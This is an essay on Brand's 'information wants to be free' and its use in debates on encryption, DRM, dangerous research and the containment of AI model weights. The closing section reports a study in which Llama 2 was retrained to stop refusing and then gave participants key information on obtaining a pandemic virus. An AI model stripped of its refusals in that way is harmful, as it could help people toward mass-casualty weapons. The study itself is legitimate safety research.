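# "Information wants to be free" and the debate over containing AI model weights

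## What Stewart Brand said in 1984

"Information wants to be free" is a saying about what happens to information once copying it costs almost nothing. It comes from a remark Stewart Brand, founder of the counterculture handbook *Whole Earth Catalog*, made in November 1984 while a room of programmers argued about how to charge for software. People now repeat it about AI because a trained model is also a file, and a copy works as well as the original.

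That file holds the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) describes these open-weight models as ones "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Other developers keep their weights closed, on servers they own or rent, so users see only the model's answers. The four strongest models in September 2026 were closed and the next four open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Whether the closed models can stay closed is now a policy question, and some of the people debating it borrow Brand's wording, as Catalini does in the title *Intelligence wants to be free*.

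### The session on the hacker ethic

Brand spoke at the first Hackers Conference, a weekend meeting at Fort Cronkhite, a former army camp just north of the Golden Gate Bridge. The 125 to 150 people who came still used "hacker" to mean a devoted programmer, though newspapers had begun to use it for people who break into computers. Brand and his colleague Kevin Kelly had organized the meeting after reading *Hackers*, a new book by the journalist Steven Levy. Turner recounts in *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* that they wanted to bring together the three generations Levy had written about: the MIT programmers of the 1960s, the hobbyists who built the first personal computers in the 1970s, and the young game writers of the early 1980s.

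Levy had drawn up a "hacker ethic" of six rules that he thought all three generations shared but had never written down. Access to computers should be unlimited. All information should be free. Hackers should mistrust authority, and judge one another by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position. People can make art with computers, and computers can change their lives for the better. The rule about information may be much older than the book. Clarke (2000), in *Information Wants to be Free*, relays a correspondent's report that Peter Samson of MIT's model railroad club was already saying "information should be free" around 1959.

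Levy chaired a discussion of these rules on the first morning, and Brand (1985) printed a lightly edited transcript the following May in *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped*, in his magazine, *Whole Earth Review*. The participants disagreed about the rule on information. Mark Miller, a programmer, had always thought intellectual property was a good idea and resented the suggestion that hackers as a group opposed it. Brian Harvey did oppose it, at least for software. He had written a version of the Logo programming language and estimated that 90 percent of it was his own work, but he had started from somebody else's program, which was itself based on other people's research. Robert Woodhead, who wrote the game *Wizardry*, gave his programming tools to anyone who asked but would not let anyone alter the game. Bill Atkinson of Apple longed to tell people about new graphics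 algorithms he had found, but he kept them secret so that IBM could not use them.

Bob Wallace's way of selling software seemed to avoid the quarrel. He sold his word processor, PC-WRITE, on a $10 diskette and encouraged buyers to copy it for their friends. People who kept using it could register for $75, which bought them a manual, telephone support and the next version. If a user's copy led someone else to register, that user received $25 of the fee. Wallace called this shareware. He had sold 6,400 diskettes, about 1,700 people had registered, and he expected to gross around $225,000 that year, though he wondered how many people would send voluntary payments to a company like Microsoft.

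Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak then complained about companies that develop a program, decide it will not sell, and refuse to let the engineer who wrote it take it elsewhere. He called that "a hiding of information, and that is wrong."

Brand spoke next and said Wallace's scheme interested him because of a paradox in what he had been hearing. "On the one hand information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable," he said, and the right piece in the right place can change a person's life. But he also said that "information wants to be free" because distributing it kept getting cheaper, and he described the two as "fighting against each other".

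Wozniak answered, "Information should be free but your time should not." Brand objected that at some scale of distribution, programmers are paid so well or so badly for their time that the result gets strange. Wozniak's distinction was close to how shareware made money. Andrew Fluegelman, who had pioneered shareware with a communications program called PC-TALK, said later in the session that his customers were mainly paying for support and reliability, and that more than half of his spending went on people who answered the telephone.

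### How the wording changed

The magazine's transcript differs slightly from what Brand said. The economist Joshua Gans found a video of the exchange and transcribed it in 2015 for the blog Digitopoly. On the tape, Brand credits the first half to Wozniak ("the point you're making Woz") and hedges both halves, saying that information "sort of wants to be expensive" and "almost wants to be free". Gans thinks the qualifiers change only the answer to who first spoke the exact phrase, which was not Brand. They matter a little more than that, because "almost" shows that Brand was describing a tendency he had noticed. If the magazine had kept the word, people would have found it hard to turn his sentence into a law of history.

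Thirty years later, Brand told Levy that he had been riffing on the rule in Levy's book (Levy 2014, *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*). Levy's rule and Wozniak's retort both used "should". Brand replaced it with "wants", and each time followed it with "because" and an economic reason.

Brand (1987) returned to the remark in *The Media Lab*, a book about MIT's Media Laboratory. He added recombining to copying and distributing as things that had become "too cheap to meter", and predicted that the tension between free and expensive "will not go away", because "each round of new devices makes the tension worse, not better." In 1984 he had described two forces in conflict without saying whether one would win. By 1987 he was predicting that neither would, and that disputes over price, copyright and casual copying would continue as long as the devices kept improving.

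In a newspaper article that November, *Finding a Balance in the Slippery Economics of an Information Age*, Brand (1987) turned the idea into business advice. He began with "Information wants to be expensive" and told sellers to watch where people were copying things freely, then set up a paid service there. He supported efforts to curb "real piracy" but called the industry's wider clampdown bad market research. Near the end he wrote, "Information wants to be free, but usually not for very long," a version of the slogan that seems to be less well known.

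The last version comes from talks Brand gave in the two years after the book, including one to a national computer security conference. Long Now's *The history of "information wants to be free"*, his own account of the phrase, preserves the text of his slide. In it, he joins the two halves with a capitalized "AND" and warns that anyone who clings "blindly to the expensive part of the paradox" will miss what is going on in the free part. He adds that smart marketers follow the free-flowing information, and so do "smart computer security people". He was advising that audience where to look, not telling them that their secrets were bound to escape.

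### Why the price goes both ways

To see the economics behind the remark, suppose a program costs $200,000 to write and $2 to copy onto a disk. Economists call the $2 the marginal cost, the cost of making one more copy once the first exists. If 10,000 people buy the program, each must pay $22 for the author to break even, with $20 going toward the writing and $2 toward the disk. With 1,000 buyers the break-even price is $202, and with 100,000 it is $4. Someone who copies the finished program doesn't have to pay for the writing, so he can charge $2 without losing money, however many copies he sells. If several copiers compete, the price will settle at roughly $2, and the author will recover none of the $200,000.

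If the program saves a small firm $1,000 a year, the firm would gladly pay $22 or $300 for it, and an author who didn't have to worry about copiers could charge several hundred dollars. The program's value to its user sets a ceiling on the price and the marginal cost sets a floor, but the author has to charge at least $20 above the floor to break even. The price within that range depends on how well the author can prevent copying, or on whether the author can sell something else that can't be copied, such as Wallace's telephone support.

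Brand's example in *The Media Lab* was Lotus 1-2-3, a $600 spreadsheet program that a user could copy in a few minutes onto about $10 worth of blank disks. Copying could get only about $10 cheaper, but more people were getting computers that could make copies, and those copies were becoming more valuable because more powerful computers could run more useful programs. These two trends help explain why he expected the tension to get worse.

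One of Brand's cases does not fit the simple arithmetic above, which implies that a program should sell for less if it is easier to copy. The software company Borland sold its Sidekick program for $55 with copy protection and $85 without, and Brand reports that the more expensive version outsold the other five to one. Buyers paid the extra $30 to be able to copy the program, because the protection got in the way of ordinary use and, Brand thought, because it insulted them. This is only one product, but it shows that customers will sometimes pay more for a program that is easier to copy, even though easy copying can also lower the price copiers charge.

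### Three claims in one sentence

People have since used the saying to make three claims that need different evidence. The price claim, which is the one in the example, is that cheap copying pushes the price of information down. The moral claim is that people ought to be free to share information. The containment claim is that information will get out whatever its holders do.

Part of the confusion comes from the English word "free", which can mean without charge or without restriction. The price claim uses the first meaning and the other two use the second. Richard Stallman, who attended the 1984 session and later founded the Free Software Foundation, distinguished the two. "By 'free' I am not referring to price", he wrote around 1990, in a passage that Clarke reprints; he meant the freedom to copy information and adapt it. Plenty of software is free only in the first sense, because it costs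 nothing but its licence forbids changing it. Stallman did not object to charging for software that the buyer may then copy for others.

The containment claim is the furthest from Brand's economics. A copier needs a copy to start from, and Lotus supplied one to every customer. Someone who guards the original and sells no copies has to worry about theft, leaks and independent discovery, which have little to do with the price of a blank disk. The standard of success also differs. Fluegelman guessed that about one in ten PC-TALK users had paid him, and he was doing well, but the keeper of a dangerous secret may fail completely if one copy reaches the wrong person. In an 1813 letter that Clarke lists among the saying's ancestors, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the owner of an idea may have it exclusively "as long as he keeps it to himself", but that it "forces itself into the possession of every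 one" the moment he divulges it.

In his saying, Brand made only one of these claims, the one about price. He gave a falling cost as the reason for "free" and contrasted it with "expensive", which would be an odd opposite for "unrestricted". In *The Media Lab* he calls piracy for resale bad and casual copying good, but he says so in a parenthesis, as his own view, and doesn't derive it from the saying. A few pages later he discusses censorship and government control of the media under a separate heading, "Information Wants to Be (Politically) Free". The bracketed word would be unnecessary if the plain phrase already had that meaning. He comes closest to the containment claim when he tells publishers to get used to "leakage", as they had got used to the photocopier, but he is writing about goods already on sale, whose sellers can lose many copies and stay in business.

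Most people who repeat the saying leave out the half about information wanting to be expensive, which suggests that "free" was about money. They usually drop the "because" clause too, so the remaining five words give no reason and readers have to guess what "wants" means. Those who take it to mean a wish that deserves respect read the saying as a moral claim. In April 1997 Jon Katz wrote in *Wired* that the saying was the "single dominant ethic" of the digital community, a line Brand copied into his history of the phrase. *Information wants to be free … and expensive* (Siklos, 2009) found media and technology people citing it almost daily to justify copying someone else's work. Big Think's *Information Wants to Be Expensive* gives the popular version as "Everything on the Internet should be free." Opponents of the slogan read it the same way, including the novelist Cory Doctorow, who wanted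 it retired even though he was himself a critic of copyright law.

Reading "wants" as a natural tendency, like that of water to run downhill, leads to the containment claim. Brand knew that the verb invited this reading. In Big Think's *What Does Information Really Want?*, from November 2009, he responded to the writer Malcolm Gladwell's objection that information cannot want anything. He said he had been using language loosely, as writers do, and that people remembered the phrase partly because it lent the process "a kind of determinism". He did not believe in that determinism, and said that information would not all be free or all be expensive. He recalled that people used to say China could never regulate the internet, and "then China regulated the Internet."

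## The saying in disputes over encryption, copyright and copy protection, 1991–2014

### Encryption and the export rules

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program he had written. A Senate bill that year urged phone and computer companies to keep their customers' messages readable by the government, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such measure became law. Friends posted the program on American bulletin boards, and copies soon turned up abroad.

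The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone sending it overseas needed an arms export licence. Officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number a codebreaker must try. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Later versions of PGP used 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same machines 2^88 times as long to break. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

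Nothing in PGP was secret. Three researchers at MIT had published its central method in the 1970s. Each user makes a pair of keys and publishes one. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key will unlock it. From 1992 PGP combined this method with a cipher that Xuejia Lai and James Massey had designed in Zurich, so the US government was trying to stop the export of software whose cipher came from Switzerland.

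The export rules also covered software but not books. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code (the form of a program that people write and read) printed at the back, but then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later PGP's makers printed the code for a newer version on more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and rebuilt the program.

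The rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and two of three appeal judges agreed with her in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government rewrote the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. People could now post encryption source code online if they notified the government, and companies could export most commercial products after a single review. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

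The controls failed mainly because foreign programmers did not need American copies; they could read the published methods and write their own programs. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to such products. The courts' contribution is harder to judge because the government relaxed the controls before a final ruling in Bernstein's case. The controls partly worked on people who did not choose their own encryption. Most users abroad took the weakened browser they were offered, and in 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-strength keys.

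Brand's phrase fits this dispute awkwardly, since people use PGP to stop information getting out. Eric Hughes still used it in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), which he wrote for a circle of programmers who promoted encryption. "Information does not just want to be free, it longs to be free," he wrote. He used the containment claim to argue that companies and governments will not keep quiet about people, so those who want privacy should encrypt their messages.

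### Barlow's forecast and Wagner's reply

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, applied the phrase to copyright in "The Economy of Ideas", a March 1994 essay in *Wired*. The essay opens with a riddle, which Samuelson and Hashimoto (2019) reprint in *The Enigma of Digitized Property*: if anyone can copy our work endlessly and send it everywhere at no cost, "how can we protect it?" And if its makers go unpaid, why would they make more?

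An earlier version of the essay was titled "Selling Wine Without Bottles". Barlow thought copyright had worked because ideas travelled in physical containers such as books and records, which are hard to make and easy to count. Without these "bottles", he thought, the law has little to control. Campus Technology's *Information Wants to Be Free . . . Again* (2005) reports that he compared the result to a sinking ship that leaks information while everyone aboard keeps digitizing whatever they can.

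Barlow credited Brand with the saying and called it an "elegant statement of the obvious". He took it to be about the natural desire of secrets to be told, and went on to compare ideas to living things that reproduce by spreading from mind to mind. The saying no longer included Brand's reason, the falling cost of distribution, although Barlow's own riddle started from it. Without that reason, the saying read almost like a law of nature. Some readers came to think the phrase was Barlow's. In April 2005, *Setting history straight* (McCullagh, 2005) carried a correction from Bruce Koball, who complained that Barlow would be getting credit for the Constitution next.

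Barlow predicted that copyright would not survive. He expected artists to earn a living from performing and from their relationship with an audience. He cited his own band, which let fans tape its concerts and had become one of the biggest live acts in America. He also warned that stricter enforcement would threaten free speech, because so much of what people now sold was indistinguishable from speech.

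Twenty-five years later, according to Samuelson and Hashimoto, copying was as common as Barlow had expected. They cite estimates of 28 million people a day using file-sharing networks and $46.3 billion worth of unlicensed software. But legislatures had strengthened copyright, and the entertainment and publishing industries had found ways to earn money online. The European Union had just approved a directive that makes sites such as YouTube liable for what their users upload unless the sites license or block it. More than five million people signed a petition against that rule, and the UN's special rapporteur on free expression objected that it would lead to prior censorship. Barlow's warning about speech has therefore held up better than his forecast about copyright.

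In *Information Wants to Be Free* (2003), the law professor R. Polk Wagner argues against the people who used the slogan. Critics of intellectual property had assumed that more control for owners means less information for everyone else. Wagner replies that even a perfectly controlled work adds to what the public can freely use, because information is intangible. Someone who pays to see a film, for instance, learns its plot and its camera tricks, and copyright does not stop her from describing the plot or imitating the tricks. Wagner adds that perfect control has never existed and probably never will. If stronger rights lead to more works, and every work gives the public ideas it can freely use, then stronger rights may in many cases increase the stock of open information.

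Wagner's argument replies to the moral claim, but it relies on a mild form of the containment claim because it requires some information to leak. It also depends on how many additional works the stronger rights lead people to create. Extending the copyright on a dead author's novel won't lead to another novel by that author, but a rule that lets a studio recover the cost of its next film might well lead the studio to make it.

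### Why copy protection breaks

Barlow expected encryption to become the technical basis for protecting most intellectual property, and the film studios were soon relying on it. But encryption is suited to keeping outsiders from reading a message, as when Alice sends Bob a PGP message that only he should be able to read. A studio selling a disc wants the buyer to watch the film but not copy it, so the recipient is also the person the studio needs to guard against.

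Locks of this kind are called digital rights management (DRM), and they all have the same weakness. The seller encrypts the film, but the buyer's player must decrypt it for viewing, so the player has to contain the key. The manufacturer can hide the key in confusing code or seal it in a chip, but every buyer has a player at home and can take it apart at leisure. Even if nobody finds the key, a camera can record the film from the screen.

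DVDs followed this course in about three years. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the studios and electronics companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996. They gave keys to player manufacturers, who paid an administrative fee and had to keep the keys confidential, and began selling discs in 1997. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools designed mainly to get around such systems. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player for Windows and extracted its keys. He seems to have wanted a player for Linux, a rival operating system that had none. The program he wrote, DeCSS, copied a film to a hard drive without the CSS protection, and within months hundreds of websites offered it.

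One of them belonged to Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted the code with an article about it. The studios sued him, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take the code down. He did, but he kept linking to other sites that had it and called this "electronic civil disobedience". Kaplan then barred him from knowingly linking to them as well.

On appeal, Corley's lawyers argued that code is speech, like a recipe or a blueprint. The Second Circuit agreed, citing the Bernstein and Junger rulings, but upheld the order. The judges reasoned that a recipe does nothing until a cook reads it and decides to act, whereas a program can unlock a film for someone who clicks a mouse without understanding the code. The government may therefore regulate what a program does, as long as it is not targeting what the program expresses. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key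 for jail cells that has a slogan engraved on it.

Kaplan's reasoning, which the appeal judges quoted at length, closely resembles the containment claim. He reasoned that a publisher could once trace pirated books back to a printing press and shut it down, but everyone who receives DeCSS can pass on perfect copies of both the program and the films. Its release therefore threatened "virtually unstoppable infringement". Kaplan took this as a reason to act early, whereas people who repeat Brand's slogan usually take it as a reason to give up on control. He admitted that DeCSS was already everywhere and that his order would mostly warn others.

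In California, the DVD industry's licensing body instead claimed CSS as a trade secret. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because the industry had not shown that CSS was still secret when a court issued the first injunction. Unlike trade-secret law, the 1998 Act still applies once the key is widely known.

The industry designed the next system, AACS, to recover from a leak. If someone exposed a key, the licensing body could stop using it and switch to another for future discs. In February 2007 a member of an online forum found a 16-byte key that worked on every high-definition disc released until then. That spring the licensing body sent legal notices to sites that had posted it. When the news site Digg complied, its users flooded the front page with the key until the management gave in, and others put it on T-shirts and into songs. Few of them probably needed it to watch a film.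 The licensing body replaced the key, but people extracted the new one before discs using it reached the shops. The old key also still unlocked the discs already sold, since those could not be changed.

### One unlocked copy

Biddle, England and two other engineers at Microsoft, which sold digital rights management (DRM), had explained in 2002 why all this should be expected. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, uses "darknet" for any means by which people share files without permission, from tapes passed around a school to Napster. The news site LWN reported in *Microsoft examines the Darknet* that they had presented the paper at a workshop on DRM.

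The argument assumes that some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed object in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if doing so is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them to one another. Copy protection therefore has to stop every buyer, because the most skilled one can share an unlocked copy with the rest. Biddle and colleagues call a system vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" attacks if one person's discovery lets all the others unlock their copies too, and their standard example is CSS.

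Suppose, for illustration, that one buyer in 100,000 can break the copy protection on a film. With a million buyers, the chance that none of them can is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If one buyer breaks it and gives the film to two people, and each recipient gives it to two more, more than two million people have it after 20 rounds, although only the first needed to know anything about encryption.

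If only ten people hold something and each has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of letting it out, the chance of any leak is about 1 in 10,000. For a real secret, the chance per person could be higher because spies seek it out. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to "widely distributed" goods, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and set aside military, industrial and personal secrets as a separate matter. Citing their paper to show that nothing can be contained therefore applies it to cases they excluded.

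Biddle and colleagues thought control could still be useful after a leak. A darknet needs a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search. Lawyers had closed Napster by attacking its central index. Later networks had no central index, but most of their users downloaded without sharing, so a small number of machines supplied most of the files and made good targets. If the courts shut the big networks down, Biddle and colleagues expected people to go on sharing among friends and classmates, where they would be hard to monitor. In completely isolated groups, even weak copy protection would be "highly effective", because each group would have to break it for itself. How much the seller loses from a leak depends on how fast the copies spread.

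They warned sellers that a copy-protected song is worth less to the buyer than the free copy, so extra security may drive paying customers away. They argued that a company competing with the darknet had to offer convenience and low prices. They thought music was more exposed than film, because in 2002 downloading a film took too long to be worth saving a rental fee of a few dollars. They also thought business software was safer, because companies mostly try to stay legal.

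### What people went on paying for

Music shops tested the advice within a few years. In February 2007 Steve Jobs of Apple pointed out that the record companies had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs online the previous year and more than 20 billion unlocked ones on CD, so the locks protected very little of the music sold. That spring EMI began selling unlocked songs through Apple's iTunes store for $1.29, compared with 99 cents for the locked version. The unlocked files also sounded better, so this was a less clean test than Borland's two versions of Sidekick. By April 2009 Apple had dropped the locks from all the music it sold.

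Sales of recorded music fell for most of the 15 years after Napster, but easy copying did not keep them down. After paid streaming took off, worldwide revenue roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, according to the trade body IFPI. Subscribers could still find nearly all the same songs for free. They paid for the convenience of a search box that worked and every album in one place. Streaming services do lock their files, mainly so that customers can't keep the music after they cancel, but their income doesn't depend on the songs staying secret.

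This is a problem for the simplest form of the price claim. The price of a single song did collapse, as the claim predicts, and ten dollars a month bought access to millions of songs. But a listener's yearly spending did not collapse in the same way, and sellers found they could charge for the service around the songs, much as Bob Wallace had charged for a manual and telephone support. The containment claim is unaffected, since copies of the songs were already circulating outside the sellers' control.

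Software that runs on the seller's own machines is a better test of containment. Google has never given its users the program that ranks search results. They send a query and get back a page of links, and copying that page does not give anyone the program. Because the program is not what Biddle and colleagues call a "widely distributed object," users have neither a locked file nor a key, and the sequence that undoes DRM cannot begin.

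People do sometimes get hold of such software or recreate it. Google announced in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Players of *World of Warcraft* studied the traffic between their computers and the game's servers and wrote substitute servers that behaved much the same, without seeing the original code. Copies of server software are still rare compared with copies of films, but this comparison probably overstates how well companies protect their software, because someone who steals code for his own use has every reason to keep quiet about it, while a film pirate wants an audience.

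Cory Doctorow had campaigned against DRM for years when he published *Information Doesn't Want to Be Free* (2014). He argued that if someone puts a lock on your property and keeps the key, the lock is not there for your benefit. He disliked the slogan because it made his cause sound like a campaign for the rights of data, and wrote that it is people who want to be free, not information. He thought that to stop copying, a government would have to let companies control what people's computers run and watch what they send each other, and that protecting film revenues did not justify this.

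Doctorow's objection concerns the moral claim and doesn't address the price claim. It gives the moral claim a better basis by resting it on people's interest in freedom, which a file can't have. It also leaves room for secrets, because someone who wants to be free may want her medical records kept private. Although he wanted to retire the slogan, Doctorow agreed with its users about containment, at least for published works. He expected copying to keep getting easier, which is why he feared how far a government would have to go to prevent it.

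## Attempts to keep dangerous knowledge secret, 1979–2026

Far fewer people initially have a weapon design or the details of a dangerous experiment than ever owned a DVD, but a single leak can do far more damage.

People who argue about secrets of this kind seldom use Brand's words. Levy, in *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*, says Chelsea Manning did. Manning was a 22-year-old US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who gave the website WikiLeaks about 260,000 diplomatic cables. She explained herself in an online chat in May 2010, but in the excerpts in Wired's *'I Can't Believe What I'm Confessing to You'* (2010) she wrote "information should be free", which is Levy's own rule and not Brand's remark. She made the moral claim that the cables belonged in the public domain, and thought that otherwise another state would use them to gain an edge. She did not argue that the cables would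 have come out anyway, although her account of the leak would discourage anyone who guards secrets. She brought in a music CD labelled something like "Lady Gaga", erased the songs and filled it with files, in an office where everyone carried discs in and out. The cables were also diplomatic reports, which nobody could have used to build a weapon.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, with the Department of Energy's permission, and worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. A draft reached George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had challenged his graduate students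 for years to design one; none had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the department.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a journalist pieces it together from public sources. On March 9, 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article on the subject, saying he would think hard before giving a nuclear weapon to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, said under oath that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. Warren kept the ban in place, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would end the right to publish as well.

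The ban lasted six months, and the lawsuit caused leaks. A group of government scientists complained to a senator that the government's court statements had confirmed Morland's design, and a student newspaper at Berkeley printed their letter. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had been running a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The first person whose entry the department classified would win. Hansen described his own deductions in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article ran in November.

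On publication, this case supports the containment claim, although the design was published long after American scientists found it in 1951. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had also found it despite the secrecy, and all had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. But the article does not seem to have brought any new country closer to having one. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and an atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which Amin could not have got from the article. India and North Korea have claimed hydrogen bombs since then, but both had built atomic bombs first.

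### Joy's proposal to stop early

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought this kind of protection was about to disappear. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves. "Once they are out, they are out," he wrote of ideas, which people can copy freely, unlike uranium.

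This is the containment claim without Brand's phrase, and Joy used it to argue for more control. If nobody can recall an idea, people should avoid producing the worst ones, so he called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He considered building defences instead, but thought they would come too late and might be as dangerous as the weapons. (Anthropic's more recent argument that biology favours attackers has something in common with this.)

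Joy's main precedent was the US decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. He explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them also helps its enemies get them. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy acknowledged that inspections would be harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit, and that they would reduce people's privacy somewhat.

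MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (September 2000) rejected Joy's proposal of relinquishment, calling it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. Joy's own forecasts partly support this criticism. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product, was quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has built one. People enforcing a ban drawn up in 2000 might have put much of their effort into the wrong field. But if people can't foresee the effects of research, they can't know it will be safe either. No government adopted relinquishment as a general policy, so Joy's essay produced no case that could test the idea.

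### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. The US government had funded both projects, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

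Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously to advise the journals to cut the details a reader would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, members thought the possible benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that approved researchers would still have received the full details.

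The journals never made the cuts the board had first advised. The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers, and NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NIH, the US health research agency, which had funded the work, said the board had taken account of clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting that February had also concluded that nobody had a workable way to give the missing details to some scientists and not others. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he submitted his revision, much as the US government had once done with encryption code. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, about half a year after the board's first advice.

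In this case, the people holding the details deliberately released them after a committee changed its mind, although six of its 18 voting members still objected to one of the papers. That makes the case weak support for the claim that science can't be censored, which people sometimes cite it to prove. It is better evidence that secrecy is awkward when the people keeping a secret want hundreds of other scientists to know it. Afterwards, the US government paid more attention to the experiments themselves. It stopped funding some work of this kind in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 with a special review, a small version of what Joy had wanted.

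### Skill and materials

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that documents alone are not enough to build a nuclear weapon. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who relied on judgment they had picked up over years of working beside older colleagues. People learn such tacit knowledge by practice and never fully write it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that the world might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the designers retired without training successors.

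"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", a 1995 paper, argues that building an atomic bomb takes practical skill that documents can't fully convey. It cites the second and third countries to build one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos and passed on a detailed description of the American bomb, yet Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949, four years after the war. Britain took until 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project. Some of that time went into making plutonium, however, so lack of skill can't explain the whole delay. An American experiment in the 1960s is also evidence against the argument. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years,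 though only on paper.

In biology, the usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and all of them failed.

The need for materials is another obstacle, and people disagreed about relying on it in an online exchange about smallpox. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He expected readers to say no and to reconsider publishing the weights of very powerful AI. One reader replied that the US government does publish such sequences, including the smallpox genome, and that this is good for research. The reader argued that anyone who wants to control knowledge instead of materials should show either that publishing the genome is a mistake or that an AI model is more dangerous. A scientist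 in the same discussion thought publishing the genome was a mistake, but admitted to being in the minority.

The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s, but only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorized to keep the live virus. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, so controlling the material has worked so far. It may not work as well in future, because companies now make DNA to order. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had bought by mail. Much now depends on whether these companies check what customers order, and most governments have left that to the companies.

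### How far AI models help

A model can answer questions about a published genome, so it might supply some of the skill that documents leave out. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested this in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They asked 17 people to pose as would-be attackers and question two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version usually refused to help. The other version, which the researchers had retrained to stop refusing, gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining a past pandemic virus. Critics objected that the study had no comparison group using an ordinary web search. The study showed that retraining removes refusals, but without that comparison it could not show that the model made an attack easier.

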